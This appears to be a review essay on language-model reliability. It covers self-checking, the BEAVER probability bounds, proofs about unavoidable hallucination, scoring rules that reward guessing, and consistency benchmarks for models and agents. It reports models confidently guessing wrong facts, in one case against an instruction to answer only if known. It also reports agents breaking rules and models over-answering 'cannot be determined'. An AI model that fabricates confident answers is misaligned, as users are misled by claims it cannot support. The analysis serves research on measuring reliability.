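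Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. The tests that decided when to stop also appear to have determined the score, so a program that passed was never replaced, just as answer keys kept right answers from being changed in the early experiments on self-correction. The gain is therefore not evidence that the programs would pass further tests. The losses without tests are small in absolute terms. The reported changes on HumanEval are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests a test set of 31 problems and losses of one to three problems.

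The figures illustrate the limit on retrying. If the weakest model had a 61% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved 99% of them within five attempts. It solved 87%, so its chance on the remaining problems must have been close to zero.

### A check that few answers pass

Some checks are useful even though they reject most correct answers. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) deals with planning problems, such as how much timber a company should buy, store and sell each quarter. A language model turns a description of the problem into a program, and a conventional solver then finds the best plan. The solver can be trusted to solve the program it receives, but the program may not match the description.

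VeriSimpl has the solver construct simple questions about each candidate program. In the timber example, a faulty program divides the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it allows at most 20 units in storage. The solver generates a plan with 21 units, which the program forbids. The language model reads only the description and, when asked whether 21 units would be acceptable, answers yes. The disagreement exposes the error. For other questions, the model gets all but one of the values in the solver's plan and has to work out the missing value.

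The system scores up to ten candidate programs in this way and runs the one with the best score. Across four sets of problems, the system was more accurate than earlier methods.

The strictest check hides every value, so the model has to find the whole optimal plan from the description alone. Abdul Rahman and colleagues call this a signal with high precision and low coverage. A match is good evidence that the program is right, because a model is unlikely to produce the solver's exact plan by accident. A mismatch is only weak evidence of an error, since the model often cannot solve the full problem even when the program is correct. Such a check suits a system that acts on the answers that pass and hands the rest to a person. It is still not sound, because a model that misreads the description while writing the program may repeat the mistake while checking.

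### Bounding the chance that a model breaks a rule

All of these checks judge one answer at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how likely a model is to break a rule, such as one against revealing private data, in response to a given prompt. It calculates this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token. Running the prompt many times gives only an estimate and can miss rare violations.

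The program begins with an empty reply and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text by every possible token. When a reply is complete, a fixed test classifies it as keeping or breaking the rule. At any moment, the total probability of 100% divides into replies that keep the rule, replies that break it, and text that the program has not yet resolved. The probability of keeping the rule therefore lies between two bounds:

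lower bound = total probability of the replies found to keep the rule

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the replies found to break it

If the replies checked so far include 90% of the total probability that keeps the rule and 3% that breaks it, the probability that a reply keeps the rule is between 90% and 97%, because the remaining 7% is unchecked. The bounds hold after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Here the prompt has already failed a 99% requirement, but the program has to continue to settle a 95% requirement.

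Proving that a prompt is risky is usually easier than proving that it is safe. If the requirement is 99%, violations with a combined probability of just over 1% prove the prompt risky, while proving it safe requires finding acceptable replies that add up to 99%. Reaching 99% is hard when replies are long, because the probability spreads over an enormous number of texts. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, insecure code and toxic language, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based method did, with less computation.

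A proof checker verifies a single output, whereas BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt follows a rule. An accepted proof is correct no matter how often the model's other attempts fail. A lower bound of 99.9% means that at most one reply in a thousand to that prompt breaks the rule, but it doesn't show whether a particular reply does. To protect a single user, a developer could run the same test on each reply and block the failures. Wadhwa and colleagues want bounds on the model itself because anyone who downloads an open model can remove such a filter.

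The bounds apply to one prompt at a time and to sampling at temperature 1, and calculating them requires access to the model's token probabilities. They also depend on the test that classifies the replies, which can be a string search, a program that analyzes code, or another language model that always returns the same result for the same text. If the test misses a kind of harmful reply, BEAVER counts those replies as acceptable, even though its bounds remain mathematically correct.

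## Whether a language model's errors can reach zero

Outside checks can block a model's wrong answers, and bounds such as BEAVER's can show that wrong answers are rare, but the model may still produce them. Several proofs seem to imply that it will always produce some. These proofs concern what programs can compute, how much a question reveals about its answer, and what training rewards. Each depends on premises that may not hold for a particular use.

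### Right answers chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood, but they apply the word to any output that differs from the right answer. They assume that:

1. a language model is a program that gives some output for every input;
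2. every question has one right answer, which some program could compute;
3. the model learns about the right answers only from examples;
4. a further program could list all the models in question, at every stage of their training.

All current models meet the last condition because they work within limited time. Xu and colleagues number the models and the questions, then define the right answer to each question as something other than the same-numbered model's answer.

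| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong on the question with its own number. More training cannot prevent this, because the list already contains the versions of the model that further training would produce. In a stronger version of the argument, answers can be any text, and the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all models numbered up to that question. The right answer to question 100, for example, differs from those of the first 100 models. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, starting with the one that has its own number and including every later one.

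The result also covers self-checking. A model combined with software that makes it review its answers or vote on them is still a program, so the same construction shows that it must also make errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating.

However, the theorem only shows that every model is wrong in some imaginable world, which may not be ours. By the same definition, a pocket calculator "hallucinates", because one can imagine an arithmetic in which 3 + 8 is not 11. If the right answers are computable, some program gives all of them. The proof therefore does not establish which real questions a model gets wrong or how often. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which would include most everyday mistakes.

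No program can do certain fixed tasks. For example, none can decide in all cases whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics, follows from another. Other tasks take too long, such as listing all of the more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 letters that use only a and b, which no current model could do. But a model can decline such a task without saying anything false. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt systems that get information about the right answers from outside, such as from a database. In their proof, they choose the right answers after fixing the model, and a source that reported those answers would change with them.

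A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. If users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on, a model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this point to answer Xu and colleagues, and prove that training can reduce the probability of error below any chosen level. This holds whatever the right answers are, provided that the training set is large enough, its questions come from the same mix as users' questions, and all its answers are acceptable.

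The program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. They don't recommend this method, which would need an absurd amount of data, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences of just 20 letters and spaces. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it doesn't show that real models can make errors negligible. Even if the average error rate across all users is low, someone whose work consists of rare questions may still get frequent errors.

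### Information that the prompt does not contain

Majumdar's reliability ceiling concerns missing information instead of missing computing power. With X for the input and Y for the right output, it is

R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much seeing the input reduces it. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

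An assistant has to order a drink for a colleague from a menu of eight equally likely options, so the uncertainty is three bits. The request is for a hot drink, which leaves four options and removes one bit. The colleague's past orders would rule out two more. The choice between the last two depends on her mood, which nobody can know in advance because she has not made up her mind.

| What the assistant knows | Drinks still possible | Ceiling | Best possible accuracy |
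|---|---|---|---|
| Only the menu | 8 | 0% | 12.5% |
| The request | 4 | 33% | 25% |
| The request and past orders | 2 | 67% | 50% |

When a model has only the request, extra information can resolve a third of the uncertainty but not another third. Majumdar proves that documents, examples or tool results can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable part.

The ceiling can also be far below the best possible accuracy. If the answers to a yes/no question are evenly split, and every input makes one answer 90% likely, the best guess is right 90% of the time but the ceiling is 53%.

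The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A model works from the prompt and from random numbers that have no connection with the right answer. Processing the prompt can lose information about that answer but cannot create any. A critique, a second draft and a vote over a hundred samples are all further processing of the same prompt, so none of them can raise the maximum accuracy the prompt allows, though they can bring a model closer to it. An assistant that overlooked the word "hot" and picked from the whole menu would be right 12.5% of the time. Rereading the request could double that to 25%, but could not raise it further.

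Accuracy can in principle reach 100% on arithmetic and formal proofs because the question already determines the answer. The model only needs to do more work, which self-checking can supply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

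A model may be unable to reach a ceiling of 100%. The first-order logic problem also has that ceiling, because each question determines its answer, but no program can solve every case.

Majumdar's argument is strongest where people disagree about what a good answer is. He proves that no checker can be perfect for such tasks if it sees only the prompt and the output and always gives the same verdict on them. He illustrates this by comparing public tests of language models. On most writing tests, the top scores had stopped rising well below the maximum, while the mathematics tests on which progress had stalled all had nearly perfect top scores. This fits the theory, though the way people or models grade writing could produce the same pattern. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can directly observe the ceiling of a real task.

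Even a low ceiling does not force a model to say anything false. The assistant can reply that the request could mean any of four drinks, or ask which one the colleague wants. Asking the user brings in new information, which reviewing the order does not.

### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument deals with factual mistakes such as wrong birthdays. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

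The first part of the argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. It assumes that this text contains no errors, that some facts follow no pattern, and that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The central result is, approximately,

share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones

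The second error rate is how often the model's own probabilities misclassify statements drawn from an even mix of valid statements and random errors. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore produce wrong ones.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Suppose one in five birthday statements in that text is the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about one in five new birthday statements would then concern someone whose birthday the text never gave. A calibrated model produces such statements at about that rate and has to invent the date, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. With some allowances subtracted, the exact bound is about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

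The theory began with earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which counted as facts only what the source of the training text can contain, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly and allows for the answer "I don't know".

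Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated in their sense, but a finished product doesn't have to be. Their proof covers only base models, and later training can change how a model responds when it is unsure.

They argue that later training often fails to do this because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". To remove the incentive, they propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

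expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

The table applies the rule to a test with 100 questions. The model answers 60 correctly without guessing, and its best guess on the other 40 is right a quarter of the time. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong overall. If it abstains on them, it gets 60 right and none wrong.

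| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Under ordinary scoring, a model that makes 30 errors can outscore one that makes none. Web search doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because a wrong guess still loses no points when the search fails. The mathematics of the incentive is beyond dispute, but how much of today's guessing it explains is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues infer the cause from the scoring rules and do not compare models trained under different rules.

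### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions about fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

The rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all answers were wrong. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%.

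In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at "high" reasoning effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The comparison is inexact because the effort settings differ, but the gap is very large.

The firm also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. With the other figures, it allows a fuller comparison of two leading models.

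| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 knew or guessed more of the answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gave more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 on the net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, a penalty that matches a threshold of 50%.

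Memorized test questions probably do not explain these results. Across 86 models, scores on the published and the secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this does not prove that guessing increased again, because the firm had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

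Companies' own figures can be much lower. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. The gap between these figures and 51% suggests that OpenAI's measure counts something different.

Scoring has also begun to change. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the firm's overall index now weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. In the example with 100 questions, guessing would add 7 points to the index and abstaining would add 11.

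Abstention replaces errors with refusals, but it also removes some right answers. In that example, the model avoids 30 mistakes but loses 10 lucky guesses. Abstention also requires the model to detect its own uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 90% confident can be wrong in up to a tenth of the answers it gives, and a false answer with 97% confidence passes the threshold. Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can avoid every false answer, but the sure ways are to refuse every question or to answer only those that a reliable source has settled.

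### Zero errors and one in a billion

For many purposes, a low enough error rate is as good as zero. The table is based on a hypothetical service that gives a billion answers a day and a user who asks it 20 questions a day for 50 years.

| Error rate | Wrong answers a day, all users | Chance that this user ever gets one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000,000 | practically 100% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 31% |
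| One in a billion | 1 | 0.04% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% |

A single user could not tell the last two rows apart, but the company running the service could, because on an average day at least one of its users gets a wrong answer.

Engineers often accept failures that are possible but very improbable. Suzuki and colleagues compare language models with data compression. For example, a record might list 1,000 events, each with a 10% chance of being a "yes". A program can use 610 bits instead of 1,000 to store any record with at most 150 yeses. It fails on the rest, which make up nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but fewer than one in a million of those that actually occur.

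How bad a failure is matters as much as how often it happens. Rabanser and colleagues take this principle from aviation and nuclear power, and score an agent's safety as

1 − probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does

They keep this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time can still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Users can tolerate a model that gets a film's date wrong once in a thousand answers, but not an agent that deletes a company's database once in a thousand tasks.

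Testing alone cannot confirm that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so engineers also combine parts that fail independently. If three parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if just 1% of each part's failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often. Language models frequently share mistakes, so combining several of them cannot justify a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A sound check, such as a proof checker, does not depend on how the model's errors are distributed.

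## How consistent current models and agents are

Even on questions that most people find easy, leading models make far more than one error in a billion answers. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 such questions. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the color of the third letter of each word. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test measures whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the details of a question change.

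### Sixteen right answers in a row

The 544 questions form 136 families of four, 79 with images and 57 with text only. Each family consists of a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

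The main score is *family pass^4*. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. *Family pass@4* only requires the model to solve the family at least once.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on family pass@4 (at least one success in four), but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4 (four successes in four). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest family pass^4 of the five, at 80.5%. Outside the top five, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the same measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%, although it solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once.

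If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must cluster in a few families. Six attempts at 544 questions make 3,264 answers, of which about 72 were wrong. Under the standard estimate of pass^k, a family with one failed attempt keeps a third of its credit, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six avoid the failure. The 7.6% loss therefore places all of the errors in roughly 11 to 15 families, with about five to seven errors in each.

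Whether voting could remove these mistakes depends on how they are spread within each family. If they are spread over all four questions, the right answer would win most votes. If they come mainly from one question that the model nearly always gets wrong, voting would make it get that question wrong every time. The overall scores fit either pattern.

The ranking is also less certain than scores given to one decimal place make it look. With only 136 families, the margin of error is roughly 4 to 5 points either way on a score of 92.4%, and nearly 7 points on 80.5%.

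### Why these are not everyday error rates

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. In May and June 2026, they gave each candidate seed question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to find the question easy to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising for a leading model to fail.

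A filter like this can greatly increase the measured error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. Models fail 900 of them once in a thousand attempts and the other 100 once in five, so the overall error rate is about 2%. The filter would keep nearly all of the 100 harder questions but only about 18 of the 900 easier ones. The error rate on the remaining questions would be about 17%.

The effect is probably strongest for the models that did the filtering and for similar ones, since a newer model may have different weaknesses. But even GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt error rate of 2.2% does not mean that it gets one in 45 ordinary simple questions wrong. The test is better suited to finding and comparing models' weaknesses.

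Future versions of the exam will probably have the same bias. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), a public competition is open until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and winning entries should help shape later versions. A lower score on a new version would therefore not show that models had become worse.

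At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the top five models. A person who got each answer right with that probability, independently, would pass only 21% of the families. Real people would probably do better because their mistakes also cluster, but the raters' single attempts cannot show how consistent they are. The test shows that models fail on questions most people can answer, but not that people are more reliable.

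### Mistakes in reading images

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Since 58% of the questions contain images, these figures imply that a question with an image produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors as one without.

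Some visual errors recur on every attempt. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of the visual understanding that people use without deliberate thought. In one example, models see a long library shelf and must say whether two more white books would fit. The expected answer is that they would, in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three attempts each and gave the opposite answer every time. In another example, all nine answers described a plough's chains as slack, when the expected answer was taut.

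In both cases, all nine answers from three companies' models were the same wrong answer, so a vote would also have been wrong. Elorian chose the examples to showcase the test, so they don't show how common such errors are. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, the model must decide whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew, and the expected answer is crew because the plane's access panels are open.

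Models still don't answer questions about images reliably when they have tools to zoom in on or measure part of an image. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and gives them tools to inspect the images and run code. Each model attempts every question three times. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. GPT-6 Astra did so on 101.

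Many models solved a similar number of questions at least once, but the top scorers solved them more consistently. More inspection did not necessarily help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60% to 59%. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show how either would have scored with more or fewer checks.

### Rewording and negation

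A model can give the same answer every time to one wording of a question and contradict itself when the wording changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests for this with 350 families of short logic questions, each made up of an original question and four rewordings with known answers. One kind of rewording adds two negations that cancel out, such as asking whether it is not the case that cats are not mammals. Another, the contrapositive, turns "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P", which means the same. Some rewordings reverse the right answer, and others only put the sentence into the passive voice.

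The table gives results from April 2026. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini ran with their reasoning setting off.

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the measure in the last column "family consistency", but it also requires correct answers. A model whose answers to all five versions reflected the same false belief would be consistent in the ordinary sense and still fail.

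The gap is too large to come from random errors. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would have passed about 95% of the families. It passed only 60.3%, mainly because certain rewordings were much harder for it. It answered both the original and the passive version correctly in 98.7% of the relevant families, but both the original and the contrapositive in only 72.4%. GPT-5.4 passed every family in two of the seven categories, but only half of the families with nested negations.

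Newer models can handle some difficult forms of negation almost perfectly. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models small logic programs and specified which of four technical meanings of "not" to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% with all four. Open models did worse, and some of their right answers seem to have been coincidences. On one set of 30 programs, two of them got 23 and 25 answers right under one meaning of "not", but only 3 and 2 under another. Each model had one attempt per question, so a perfect score is evidence of a low error rate, but not that the model would get the same result over many repetitions.

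A model's probabilities can also contradict each other even when its written answers do not. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) checks whether the probabilities that models give to related statements obey the rules of logic. For example, "Rex is a dog" should be at least as probable as "Rex is a poodle", because every poodle is a dog. Models often failed the tests of negation. Larger models were not always more consistent; smaller ones were more likely to give the broader statement the higher probability. The paper cautions that this does not mean larger models are worse at reasoning overall.

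### Agents on repeated runs

Inconsistency can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may issue a refund or change a booking without anyone checking first. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test on which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) was below 25%. The test has since had several successors, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists two of them, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, among its legacy evaluations. Inconsistency has persisted on newer tests, as Kimi-K3's mixed results on E-Bench showed.

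In a broader study, Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The study has twelve measures in four groups.

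| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same types of action, same order of actions, same cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data formats, or rewording |
| Predictability | How well stated confidence matches success, overall and from task to task (three measures) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are |

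An overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves safety separate. Over the 24 months, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order.

The measure of outcome consistency needs careful reading. It is the average of (2p − 1)² used in the earlier comparison of Models A and B, with p now the measured share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. With five runs, each task contributes one of three values:

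| Successes in five runs | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task on every run therefore gets a perfect score of 1. This follows from measuring consistency separately from success, but it means the score can fall as an agent improves. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its true consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. It returns to 0.64 only when the chance of success reaches 90%.

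Surprisingly, the study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The formula may also contribute, because small models may score well simply by failing the hardest tasks every time. pass^k avoids this problem, since an agent that always fails scores 0, but it mixes consistency with accuracy, so it is safer to read the two measures together.

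Five runs also make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and its average score would be 0.2. The version of the paper presented at a 2026 conference also corrects a mistake in an early version's consistency calculation.

The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On Gu and Chen's short logic questions, by contrast, a purely grammatical change did little harm. Chance alone could lower the robustness scores a little. Each score is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so chance gains above 1 can't offset chance losses. But the scores for tool failures and format changes use the same formula and were mostly near 1, so the sensitivity to wording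 is probably real.

Faulty tasks can also distort such results. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy across agents and made their stated confidence look more accurate, since an agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps partly because an agent that is wrongly failed on every run of a faulty task counts as perfectly consistent on that task.

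The study covers only two sets of tasks, and each agent used the same tools and instructions throughout each set. It also predates GPT-6 and the other leading models of late 2026. Its conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy is well supported for the models it tested, but the size of the lag may have changed since.

### What changes when a model reasons for longer

Most of these results show what a user gets from a finished system. They cannot show how much self-checking contributed, because the testers did not run the same system with and without it. Two of the tests come closer to measuring its contribution by varying how much a model reasons before it answers.

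Gu and Chen ran two models with reasoning off and then at a high setting. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini got all five answers right in 85.4% of families, up from 60.3%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. GPT-5.4 passed 303 of the 350 families in each setting, but not the same 303. Each category in the table has 50 families.

| Category | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning high |
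|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 43 | 50 |
| Syllogisms | 47 | 47 |
| De Morgan's laws | 50 | 50 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 46 | 10 |
| Multi-step inference | 50 | 50 |
| Nested negation | 25 | 47 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 | 49 |
| Total | 303 | 303 |

Reasoning gained 36 families in three categories and lost 36 in another, so errors moved from some questions to others while the total stayed the same.

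The losses came from a single answer, "Cannot be determined", which GPT-5.4 gave to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions with reasoning off and 119 with reasoning high. All of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen describe this as excessive caution, but some of it may depend on how the questions treat the word "some". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorns are white, because there may be no unicorns. If the test expects the everyday inference, a model that reasons more formally will lose points for an answer that many logicians would defend. Without the quantifier questions, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

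Prompting the models to reason step by step had almost no effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 points, which could be chance, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. The instruction did not reproduce the effect of the models' built-in reasoning setting.

Humanity's First Exam also compared levels of reasoning effort and found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model can recheck arithmetic by redoing it, but if it has misread an image, further reasoning may start from the same misreading, as in Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images.

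Neither comparison isolates self-checking. A model that reasons for longer may check its answer, but it may also break the problem into smaller steps, try another method or keep better track of the question. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the first answers fixed, add a review, and compare the results with those of longer first attempts that use the same total computation.

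Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This comparison is weaker because it mostly involves models that also differ in other ways.

Their measures of predictability test one part of self-checking directly. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in its work. In recent models, average confidence has come closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence matches its success rate perfectly, even though its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures has generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it has not improved noticeably, and it has worsened in some of the newest models tested.
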